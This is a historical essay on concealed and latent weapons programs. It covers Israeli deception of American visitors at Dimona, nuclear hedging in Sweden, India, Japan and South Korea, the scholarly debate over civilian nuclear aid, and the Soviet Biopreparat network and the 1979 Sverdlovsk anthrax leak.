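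In one American report, dated 2 December 1960, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee correctly stated that the Dimona project included a "plutonium separation plant". Burr and Cohen (2024) made the report public in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. The committee did not explain how it knew about the plant, and it may have presumed that a weapons project would need one. President Eisenhower's advisers argued about the finding on 19 December. His science adviser was doubtful, while John McCone, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, thought it made no sense for Israel to do only "part of the job". The finding dropped out of later intelligence estimates, and nobody has established why.

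From 1961 most American analysts assumed that Dimona had no separation plant. They thought that building one would require a new political decision and take about two years, and they expected to notice the construction. They therefore treated the plant's assumed absence as their main evidence that Israel had not decided to make weapons.

Ben-Gurion encouraged this belief with a partial admission. In May 1961 he told President Kennedy that Israel would have a small pilot plant for separation in three or four years, as a step towards nuclear power. The American note-taker had trouble following him because he spoke quickly and in a low voice. In January 1964 the staff at Dimona told American visitors that they had postponed the pilot plant indefinitely. They showed the visitors the space intended for it while the real plant was under construction on the same site.

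### Guests at Dimona

Kennedy had made an American visit to Dimona a condition of meeting Ben-Gurion. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* describes how two American scientists toured the unfinished complex on 20 May 1961. Its director, Manes Pratt, told them that Israel was gaining experience for a future nuclear power industry, and they came away "satisfied that nothing was concealed from them". Pratt's staff had mentioned that they might later double the reactor's power, which would also have let it make more plutonium, but the visitors took this only as a sign that the original design was sensibly cautious.

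The second visit, in September 1962, lasted about 40 minutes. Two Americans who had come to inspect Soreq were driving back from the Dead Sea with their host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman. He remarked that they were passing Dimona and offered to arrange a meeting with the director. The Americans did not enter every building and were unsure whether they were inspectors or guests. The Israelis invited them back the next morning, but accepting would have delayed their trip home by four days. Ne'eman later said he had devised the visit as a trick to relieve the pressure for a proper one. The State Department nevertheless told Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the visit had confirmed Israel's account of the reactor.

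Later visits were longer, and Israel prepared for them more thoroughly, with staff spending weeks camouflaging parts of the complex to make the reactor and its equipment fit the civilian story. The United States had its best chance to see through this at the visit planned for January 1965. The State Department asked for two days on site, the reactor's operating records, the right to take independent measurements and a check on the whereabouts of any plutonium. These would have let the visitors attempt a material balance. Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*, report that Levi Eshkol, Ben-Gurion's successor, refused outright. He insisted that the Americans were "invited guests of Israel" and not inspectors, and Washington did not push back.

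The team got about ten hours on a Saturday. The Israelis ended the visit in the late afternoon, before the Americans had seen inside all the buildings, and did not allow questions about foreign uranium. American intelligence already knew that Israel had secretly bought uranium concentrate from Argentina. Pratt said that the spent fuel would probably go back to France, but none of it did. Cohen and Burr now write that Israel reprocessed the reactor's fuel every six months once the underground plant was running.

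The visitors also found idle or half-built institutes, low morale and no approved research budget for the coming year. Cohen and Burr think the slowdown was real but that Israel used it to support the civilian story. In an assessment that the National Security Archive has published, American officials wrote that Dimona was hard to explain except as a source of weapons material. They then inferred from its slow pace that Israel might have found it unsuitable even for that.

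The embassy in Tel Aviv tried a more promising test that did not depend on a guided tour. Its staff compared the money invested at Dimona with the number of scientists there. In a report also published by the National Security Archive, they calculated that Dimona would have needed about three times as many nuclear scientists as lived in all of Israel to bring its investment per scientist down to the level of the best-equipped laboratories elsewhere in the country. The embassy's science attaché, Robert Webber, was certain that the Israelis wanted weapons and suspected that they were hiding something. But the calculation could not show where to look, and the visiting teams kept reporting that they had found nothing.

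### From the February sources to the 1969 understanding

In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel had finished a separation plant at Dimona, or was about to, and was running the reactor at full capacity. They thought Israel could assemble a weapon within six to eight weeks. Hughes (1967), the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote in *Nuclear Developments* that he could "neither prove nor disprove" the claims. Nobody had seen the plant or had physical evidence of it, but he considered the allegations plausible and wanted the next inspection team to check them. The ambassador, Walworth Barbour, preferred a more sceptical paper from the department's Near East bureau. In a letter printed by the Jewish Virtual Library, he wrote that he was "pleased" by its caution and that Dimona did not seem to be "running at full blast".

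The next team went in April. Historians do not know whether its members had heard about the sources. The team reported categorically that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. In their preliminary report, published by the National Security Archive, the members warned that the fuel in the reactor held about 6 kilograms of plutonium and that Israel could probably build a modest separation plant in 12 to 18 months. They recommended that Americans witness the spent fuel leaving the country. About a month later, as war with Egypt approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices using plutonium from Dimona, which the public learned only in 2017.

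In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that the United States would accept Israel as a nuclear power as long as Israel did not declare itself one. The last American visit to Dimona took place that year. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it no longer needs anyone to believe that the complex is civilian.

### Did Washington want to know?

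Some of the people involved thought that American officials had deliberately ignored the evidence. Dino Brugioni, a CIA photo analyst, said that U-2 spy planes photographed the excavations in 1958 and that his office judged the site probably nuclear. His director showed the pictures to Eisenhower and to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and neither reacted. Brugioni got the impression that Eisenhower wanted Israel to have the bomb. John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv from 1964 to 1968, believed that colleagues sympathetic to Israel had held back information.

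These recollections date from decades later, and the president may not have reacted to the photograph simply because he was busy. The 1961 post-mortem does not mention the U-2, but its classification was probably too low to allow it. The agencies' lost memoranda and misread remarks are enough to explain the delay before 1960, though they do not rule out Brugioni's account.

Good evidence shows that senior American officials in the 1960s did want to know what Israel was doing at Dimona. Kennedy pressed for the first visit almost from his first week in office. When Eshkol asked in 1964 to postpone the next visit until after an election, the State Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission called his reason a "pretext" and insisted on going. Intelligence analysts also did not simply accept the visitors' findings. Months after the 1961 tour, they concluded that Israel meant, at the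 least, to be able to build weapons promptly if it chose to, which is hedging, and that it might already have decided to build them. Israeli records that became public by accident show Eshkol telling colleagues he feared the visitors would discover the separation plant and expose him as a liar to the American president. He would have had less reason to worry if he had thought the Americans were only pretending to look.

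Deception therefore explains the visitors' reports quite well. The visitors wrote confidently in secret documents, where they had no need to flatter Israel, and a short guided tour was unlikely to reveal a plant deep underground. Deception doesn't explain as well why the United States settled for such tours. Successive administrations wanted to tell Nasser that Dimona was peaceful, and proof that it wasn't would have forced them into a confrontation with a friendly government. American officials suspected Israel enough to keep sending scientists, but would not risk a quarrel to get them the access they needed. By 1969 Nixon was prepared to leave the matter alone. The records released so far do not show when his government, or any earlier one, learned for certain about the underground plant.

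## Civilian nuclear programs kept as weapons options, from the 1950s on

Israel hid its plutonium separation plant because its discovery would have pointed to a weapons program. Other countries have built such plants openly, declared them to the IAEA and used them for civilian work, so they needed no cover story. Outsiders worried about how fast a government could turn its plant to military use if it changed its mind.

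### Why enrichment and separation matter most

A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and obtaining one of them is the hardest part of building one. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons need a much higher share than power reactors do, but the same kind of plant can supply both. Separated plutonium comes from a reprocessing plant like the one under Dimona, and it can be used in new reactor fuel or in a bomb.

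A country with power reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant usually buys its fuel abroad, and its plutonium stays in the spent fuel. Either kind of plant would give it a way to produce material for a weapon. Such a plant is also hard to justify on cost for a country with only a few reactors, as Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Building one is therefore a better indicator of military interest than building a power station, though a government may also pay extra for fuel that no foreign supplier can cut off.

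### Sweden's heavy-water reactors

Sweden started its nuclear program in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. Miller, quoting the historian Thomas Jonter, writes that energy would be "the main aim" and plutonium for weapons "a side effect". The early reactors used natural uranium and heavy water, so they needed no enriched fuel from abroad. By about 1960 the governing Social Democrats disagreed over whether to build weapons. They settled on "freedom of action", which meant putting off the decision while research continued.

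Sweden's weapons option turned out to depend on the United States, which had supplied the heavy water. Using that water for weapons would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington, and from April 1960 American policy was explicitly to discourage a Swedish bomb. Sweden would also have needed a reprocessing plant, which its small reactor program could not justify economically until 1975.

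By 1963 the program's own officials had worked out that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium made more financial sense. These reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons, and their fuel would come from the United States on condition of inspections. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage countries to choose these reactors.

Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. The choice of reactor was one reason it decided against a bomb, along with political opposition and the needs of the conventional forces. Swedish planners had expected the civilian program to support the military one, but the people responsible for affordable electricity preferred the reactor that was worse for weapons.

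### India's "peaceful" explosion

India kept a weapons option within its civilian nuclear program and later used it. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but neither supplier secured a right to inspect it. CIRUS started up in 1960. A few years later India opened a plant near Bombay to separate plutonium, which it said would fuel future power reactors.

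On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The label was more plausible then than it is now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging and mining. The NPT, which India had not joined, also has an article on sharing the benefits of such explosions. India could therefore say that it had kept its peaceful-use promise to Canada. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

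Inspectors could not have settled the dispute over India's nuclear test, because a nuclear explosive for moving earth works the same way as a bomb. Everyone knew what India had done and where the plutonium came from, but they disagreed about what the word "peaceful" allowed. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists who led the project, acknowledged that the device had been a bomb. India openly tested weapons the following year.

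The explosion changed the terms for other countries buying civilian technology. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it led the United States to press for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules among the main sellers, and helped bring about a much stricter American export law in 1978. That law required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992.

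### Counting Japan's plutonium

Japan began a large nuclear energy program in the 1960s to reduce its dependence on imported energy. It planned to separate plutonium from spent fuel and use it in breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, or in mixed fuel for ordinary reactors. The breeders never reached commercial use. The ordinary reactors were shut down after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and only some have restarted. Japan was left with far more plutonium than it could use.

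By the Japanese government's count, the country owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. Only about 8.6 tonnes were in Japan. The rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The sums are simple:

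- Whole stock: 44,000 kg ÷ 8 kg = 5,500 significant quantities
- Stock in Japan: 8,600 kg ÷ 8 kg = 1,075 significant quantities

These figures measure material, not the number of bombs Japan could soon have. Japan would still need a weapon design, people to build and test the other components, and a way to deliver the weapon. It would also have to take plutonium that IAEA inspectors monitor, and it could not collect most of it without British and French help. A country with a finished design and ten significant quantities of plutonium might be closer to a weapon than Japan is with thousands.

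The stock is also poor evidence of intent. A small arsenal would need only a tiny fraction of it, and the failed breeders and idle reactors adequately explain the surplus. But the stock does make accounting harder. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had come up short by 206 kilograms of plutonium over about 25 years, or almost 26 significant quantities. Officials later attributed most of the gap to faulty estimates and reduced it to 59 kilograms. Nobody showed that any plutonium had left the plant, but the episode shows that the material balance at a large civilian plant can be uncertain by several bombs' worth.

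Evidence about Japanese intentions has to come from people and documents, and it is mixed. A 1969 foreign ministry policy paper recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. But the nuclear industry has a strong interest in staying peaceful, because a weapons program could cut off its imported uranium. Miller notes that after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing the weapons option.

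### The hedger and the hider

In the 1960s many forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar and former official, tried to explain why so few appeared. He identified hedging as a strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. A hedging state may be anywhere from weeks to a few years from a bomb, and some states only appear to have the option. Levite found that states often hedge after halting a weapons program, so that they can restart it. He gave the United States much of the credit for the political climate in which states stopped short of the bomb.

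A state that keeps a weapons option may want others to notice it. In March 1977 a senior Yugoslav commander, General Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing facility outside Belgrade. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a recent book chapter, uses this threat to introduce three ways an unarmed state can deter an attack. It can threaten to build the bomb in response, threaten to retaliate later with weapons it does not yet have, or leave the attacker unsure whether it already has some. The first works only if the attacker believes the state will stay unarmed if it is left alone. If rivals expect it to build the bomb anyway, its capability may invite the attack it was meant to prevent.

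The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach built the Nuclear Latency dataset to find out how common this option is. Earlier measures had relied on indirect signs such as steel production and the supply of chemical engineers. One measure gave Colombia and Peru the highest possible score in 2001, although neither could produce material for a weapon. Fuhrmann and Tkach instead looked for enrichment and reprocessing plants in the records of 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and they required at least two independent sources for each plant.

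One dataset lists 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries built nuclear weapons and 21 did not. In a preliminary analysis, countries with such plants were less likely to be the target of military disputes. The total counts a laboratory that could separate a little plutonium the same as an industrial plant, though the dataset records size so that researchers can exclude the small ones. It also omits any undiscovered plants. The dataset measures capability, whereas hedging requires a deliberate choice. Belgium is among the 21, for example, but having a reprocessing plant does not by itself show that it wanted to keep a weapons option.

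Vipin Narang, another political scientist, separates hedging from hiding. A hedger holds back to avoid the consequences of openly going nuclear, such as sanctions or a rival's decision to do the same. A hider has decided to build the bomb and wants to present it, in words that Miller quotes, "as a fait accompli". Inspectors must find a hider's secret facilities, and discovering an undeclared plant may be enough to show that the state is seeking the bomb. With a hedger, they may have to judge the intentions of a state that has declared all its facilities and is still undecided.

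A state hiding a weapons program may be better off without a nuclear energy program. In 1983 the CIA judged that an Iraqi weapons capability by the 1990s would depend critically on the foreign supply of a reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely without outsiders noticing. A state can also combine a declared energy program with undeclared work, as Iran did. Levite (2019) advises analysts to consider alternative explanations for the nuclear activity they observe. For instance, a mothballed reprocessing laboratory might be the remains of an abandoned program or a way to restart it.

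### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

Two well-known studies seem to disagree on whether the spread of civilian nuclear technology leads to more weapons programs. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, and he concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

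Miller studied power reactors instead of agreements, comparing countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. He counted a country as having an energy program if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction, and he left out research reactors. He also tested whether energy programs attract intelligence attention and sanctions. His main comparisons, before statistical controls, are below.

| | With energy program | Without |
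|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of starting a weapons program | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons seekers that succeeded | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| U.S. assessments that underestimated a weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| U.S. assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Chance that a weapons seeker faced U.S. sanctions in a given year | 29% | 8.9% |

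The first row is weak evidence against Miller. The risk is more than twice as high with an energy program, but the percentages work out to about four program starts in one group and eleven in the other, and richer industrial countries are more likely to build both reactors and bombs. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, and some also for security threats and alliances. In seven, energy programs were associated with a slightly lower risk, and in none was the effect clearly different from zero.

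That is good evidence against a very large effect but much weaker evidence of no effect. In one of the models, the odds of seeking weapons were still 40 percent higher for countries with energy programs, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases. Miller acknowledges the limited statistical power but answers that most of his estimates are small and negative, which is not what one would expect if energy programs strongly encouraged weapons.

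Much of the disagreement with Fuhrmann arises because he and his critics count different things. Miller lists 24 countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor in the period Fuhrmann covered. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also among the eight weapons seekers that Miller counts as having no energy program. The same country can therefore support Fuhrmann's finding about assistance and count against a link between power reactors and bombs. India's CIRUS reactor is the kind of help that worries Fuhrmann, but Miller counts India as having an energy program because of its power reactors, which did not supply the plutonium for the 1974 test.

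Miller accepts that cooperation agreements may raise the risk. The two disagree mainly about power reactors, which Fuhrmann includes among the dangerous kinds of help, and about policy. Fuhrmann wants suppliers to reconsider their willingness to help, while Miller wants the United States to export more so that it has more influence over buyers. A government that already wants a bomb also has a good reason to sign cooperation agreements, so the association Fuhrmann relies on cannot alone show how often the help created the temptation.

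Miller argues that a nuclear power program makes a weapons program technically easier but politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch the power program's purchases, people and buildings, and foreign governments can cut off its supplies. The point about supplies has decent historical support. In the 1970s, American threats to stop nuclear supplies helped persuade South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programs.

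The intelligence figures offer limited reassurance. They cover 60 declassified assessments of 15 countries, which may not be typical of the secret ones. Counting both misses and false alarms as errors, about 37 percent of assessments were correct for countries with energy programs and 33 percent for the others. American analysts missed less when a country had power reactors, but mostly because they raised more false alarms. They also mostly underestimated South Africa, although it had an energy program and used it to justify the enrichment plant that supplied its bombs.

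### South Korea and Japan since 2025

Mentioning the weapons option is still politically dangerous in Japan. On 18 December 2025 an unnamed security official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The next day the government reaffirmed its three principles of not possessing nuclear weapons, not producing them and not allowing them into the country. A month earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had declined to tell parliament whether all three would be kept in the revision of Japan's security strategy planned for 2026. That debate has centred on the third principle, which affects visits by American ships rather than whether Japan builds its own bomb.

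South Koreans discuss the subject more openly, and polls in 2025 found that about three quarters of them favored having their own nuclear weapons. Interest had grown under President Yoon Suk Yeol. In 2024 Elbridge Colby, who later became the Pentagon's policy chief, publicly encouraged South Korea to build a bomb so that the United States could concentrate on China. After Yoon's impeachment, when it was unclear who controlled the armed forces, the Federation of American Scientists warned that a nuclear arsenal would have made the crisis much more dangerous.

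Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected nuclear weapons but wants South Korea to be able to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. South Korea has a much stronger commercial case than Sweden had, because it runs more than two dozen power reactors and sells reactors abroad. But a domestic enrichment plant would weaken the threat of a fuel cut-off, which helped stop South Korea's weapons program in the 1970s.

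## Biopreparat inside Soviet civilian industry, 1973–1989

The Soviet Union had to hide its biological weapons work after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, whereas Japan and Sweden could build their nuclear plants openly because the plants were legal. The Soviet army kept its secret institutes, and the government built a second, larger network inside the civilian industry that made medicines and other products from microbes. Biopreparat, which ran this network, is the largest embedded program known.

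### The scientists who asked for a weapons program

The Soviet government decided to expand its biological weapons work shortly before it signed the treaty. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, when the army's older program had stalled and some commanders wanted to close it. Soviet biology was also in poor shape. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and biologists could not openly teach the subject until 1964.

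Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with Western genetic engineering, and he argued that the United States would probably use it to make weapons. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several former weapons scientists also told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons and wanted influence and research money. If they were right, the military program was partly a way to pay for civilian science, which probably improved the cover because some of the people involved really wanted to do the civilian research.

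Soviet officials doubted that the United States had ended its biological weapons program after President Nixon announced in 1969 that it would. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former Army laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still at work. The usual Soviet account was that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the projects to universities and companies. Moscow was starting to move its own weapons work into civilian institutions, though it kept the military ones as well.

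American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake". The campaign's effect is uncertain because none of the Politburo papers available to historians mentions it.

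The Soviet government also had little reason to fear exposure. Britain's draft of the convention had included a ban on weapons research and provisions for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it said it had no biological weapons.

### 1973 or 1974?

Historians and former officials give different founding dates for Biopreparat, mainly because the government created it in stages:

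- **1971:** A top-secret edict gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, according to Zilinskas.
- **1972:** The government set up an interagency council on molecular biology and genetics to plan the work. Its members came from the military, the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries.
- **1973:** The Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a joint decree launching the program.
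- **April 1974:** The civilian agency for the microbiological industry issued the order that formally established Biopreparat, and in June it transferred existing factories to it.

Two well-known accounts, FAS's *Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry* (1998) and Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999), use the 1973 date. *Biohazard* is the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, who wrote it with a journalist after leaving for the United States. The most consistent reading is that the leadership approved the program in 1973 and Biopreparat was founded as an organization on 24 April 1974.

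### Who was really in charge

On paper, Biopreparat belonged to the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry (Glavmikrobioprom), a civilian agency formed in the 1960s under the Council of Ministers. A Ministry of Medical and Microbiological Industry replaced the agency in the mid-1980s. By the end of the Soviet period, the responsible minister, Valery Bykov, held the title of minister of medical industry.

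In practice, Biopreparat took its orders from the Defense Ministry's 15th Directorate, which the General Staff created in the early 1970s to run the expanded program. General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and former health minister, led the directorate until 1985. The Defense Ministry also paid for Biopreparat, and Biopreparat's staff called the ministry "the Customer". Alibek and Handelman write that a general administered the program's budget through a special department of the state planning committee, because the leadership considered the figures too secret for the civilian officials who handled the rest of the economy.

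Biopreparat's senior managers were military officers posing as civilians. Its first director was a major general in the reserves. Alibek, a colonel, never wore his uniform and carried two versions of the internal passport that every Soviet citizen needed. One gave his military rank and the other identified him as a civilian employee. The headquarters occupied the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff's former mansion on a quiet Moscow street.

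Biopreparat was only one part of the Soviet program, and the parts are easy to confuse:

| Organization | Main role |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Defense | Ran its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea |
| Biopreparat | Ran research institutes at Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad and Lyubuchany, and a production base at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Developed weapons against livestock and crops |
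| Ministry of Health | Worked mainly on defence against disease and biological attack |
| Academy of Sciences | Contributed genetic research from four or five institutes |

### How large it was

Estimates of the program's size depend on what they include. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a history of Biopreparat based partly on Russian archives, Rimmington (2021) gives a somewhat higher staff figure for the agency than Alibek does. An older FAS page gives a much lower figure for the whole Soviet program.

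| Source | Staff | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Alibek and Handelman | About 30,000 in Biopreparat and over 60,000 in the whole program in the late 1980s | More than 40 |
| Rimmington | 30,000–40,000 in Biopreparat | Five main research institutes and five convertible factories, plus design and pilot facilities |
| FAS | 25,000–32,000 in the whole program | About 40 in Biopreparat, a dozen of them major |

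A reasonable range for Biopreparat is therefore 30,000 to 40,000 people at about 40 sites. The total for the whole Soviet program is much less certain. Alibek's figure includes equipment designers, whom other authors may have left out. None of these numbers shows how many people knowingly worked on weapons.

### Real medicines and convertible factories

By 1988 Biopreparat controlled the domestic production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines, and its managers were negotiating with Western drug companies. The wider industry also made food supplements and grew microbes as a source of protein. It needed large tanks for growing microbes, which would have looked odd in a small medical laboratory.

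It is hard to say how much of Biopreparat's work was civilian. The Federation of American Scientists describes the staff as more or less evenly divided between weapons and cures or antidotes. At the research institutes, ordinary civilian work may have been only about 15 percent of the effort. Both figures could be right, since antidotes can also be part of a military program and the factories had more civilian customers than the institutes did.

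A second government edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. It gave Soviet institutes a believable reason to hire geneticists and buy new equipment, and the reason was also true, because the country badly needed modern biology.

Some of Biopreparat's factories had a hidden wartime role long before the organization existed. In 1957 the government began building a chemical plant at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk, and in 1958 it ordered another at Omutninsk, near Kirov. Both were to make civilian products in peacetime but could switch to biological agents in a war. A technical bureau under the Defense Ministry helped develop such plants and kept their military sections ready. Biopreparat took over both factories and most of the bureau's key staff in 1974.

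These factories broke no treaty when the government first planned them. The BWC later made their wartime purpose illegal, but the buildings and their peacetime products could stay the same. An inspector who checked everything a plant sold might have found nothing wrong. The plants resembled the nuclear facilities of a hedging state, except that Soviet planners had already decided what the plants would make in a war.

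The Ministry of Agriculture had used similar cover. Alibek grew up in Alma-Ata, the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan, across the street from a rusting factory where he and other children played. Years later he read in old reports that the ministry had made agents against crops and livestock at the factory until the early 1960s. He writes that the ministry put many of its facilities in town centres to hide their military connection.

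### A defensive program as the second cover story

The Soviet Union had a real need for scientists who studied dangerous diseases. Between 1918 and 1927, plague infected 1,384 people in the Russian republic alone and killed most of them. *Growth of the Anti-Plague System during the Soviet Period* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2006) describes how a dozen tsarist-era laboratories grew into a network of more than 100 facilities in 11 Soviet republics. Its staff monitored rodents, trained doctors and contained outbreaks.

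In the early 1960s the government gave parts of the anti-plague network a secret task called Problem 5, which was to defend the country against biological attack and dangerous exotic diseases. During the 1970s some of the network's institutes also began helping Ferment, the offensive program against humans. Few facilities took part directly, but the network was so centralized that the military could benefit from discoveries made anywhere in it.

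*The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) explains how the Soviet defensive program, Problem 5, protected the offensive one, Ferment. The defensive program provided a cover story, which Soviet officials called a "legend". If a local official became curious about a Biopreparat institute, the staff could say that it did secret defensive work. This explained the guards, the dangerous microbes and the silence, which an ordinary medical story could not do. Biopreparat's weapons scientists knew about Problem 5, but most scientists working on Problem 5 did not know about Ferment.

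The arrangement also saved the weapons scientists some work. Anti-plague researchers had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the Defense Ministry. Military analysts followed the researchers' projects and requested anything useful through the Ministry of Health. KGB officers once broke into the safe of a scientist at the anti-plague institute in Rostov and took all his handwritten notes on plague genetics.

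One anti-plague institute, at Volgograd, did look out of place. The others studied diseases that occurred naturally in their regions and supervised field stations there. Volgograd, which a 1971 decree assigned entirely to Problem 5, had no local disease area and no field stations. It still built up a large collection of the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, two diseases rare in the Soviet Union. From 1983 to 1990 it worked closely on them with two Biopreparat institutes. An outsider who compared it with the other anti-plague institutes would have had good reason to ask questions, though the collection could also have served a defensive purpose.

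Defensive work would not have needed so much secrecy. Zilinskas finds it ironic that Soviet scientists published so little about work that was legal. But the claim that the work was defensive was meant mainly for people inside the country, who were used to military secrets and could not check it.

### What the staff knew

Biopreparat's employees heard different stories depending on their clearance. Some heard that their institute did civilian research, and others that it did secret defensive work. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially learned that the program was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo, about 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance.

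Zilinskas concludes that most people who worked on Ferment did not know its ultimate purpose. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, thought that only a very naive person could have failed to guess it. They may have been talking about different people, since a scientist who spent years making a microbe resist antibiotics had more reason to doubt the official story than a technician who maintained air filters. Former employees also have a motive to play down what they knew.

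Each institute had two KGB departments to control its documents and communications. The institutes used post office box numbers as addresses. In tests over the Novosibirsk region, an aircraft with civilian markings sprayed a harmless substitute for a biological agent. Scientists at the Defense Ministry's institutes learned about the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but their superiors told them the Americans were violating it. Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the treaty had come into force, but did not print the articles that ban the weapons and require states to get rid of existing ones.

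The authorities let anti-plague researchers publish some of their results. A complete ban would have attracted attention in a field where scientists normally publish. Some of these papers could have counted as biological defence, but the journals never described them that way.

Respected scientists also helped make the program look innocent, whether or not anyone intended it. Domaradskij, deputy director of the interagency council that planned the work, later published a memoir privately in Russian. In *Return to Obolensk*, a writer who had obtained a barely legible translation of it describes worrying that a program designer named Zhdanov might be Victor Zhdanov, the virologist who had proposed the global smallpox eradication campaign. A scientist named Zhdanov was among those who urged the Central Committee in 1971 to apply the new genetics to weapons.

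### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the industrial city of Sverdlovsk in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. The compound held one of the Defense Ministry's own institutes, which had made biological agents there since long before Biopreparat existed, though some accounts wrongly call the leak a Biopreparat accident. The institute's stated purpose was research on military hygiene.

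The first public report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show how US intelligence assessments changed. On 15 October the CIA noted that the city had a suspected biological warfare installation but found too little evidence to blame it. Analysts then reexamined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the evidence pointed "strongly to an illegal store of biological agents".

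Soviet officials said that people had eaten contaminated meat. The story was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. Other parts of it were weaker, such as the claim that so many victims were men because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. American analysts believed that some victims had inhaled spores and that others had later eaten meat from infected cattle, which would explain why people kept dying for nearly two months. Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease, so he doubted the analysts' sources, most of whom were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had also noticed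 nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible", and the next year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could visit the city. Autopsy samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1993 his team finished mapping where the victims had been at the time of the release, and nearly all of them had been in a narrow band downwind of Compound 19. The analysts had therefore been right about the source. But older research showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so they had not needed the infected cattle to explain the late deaths.

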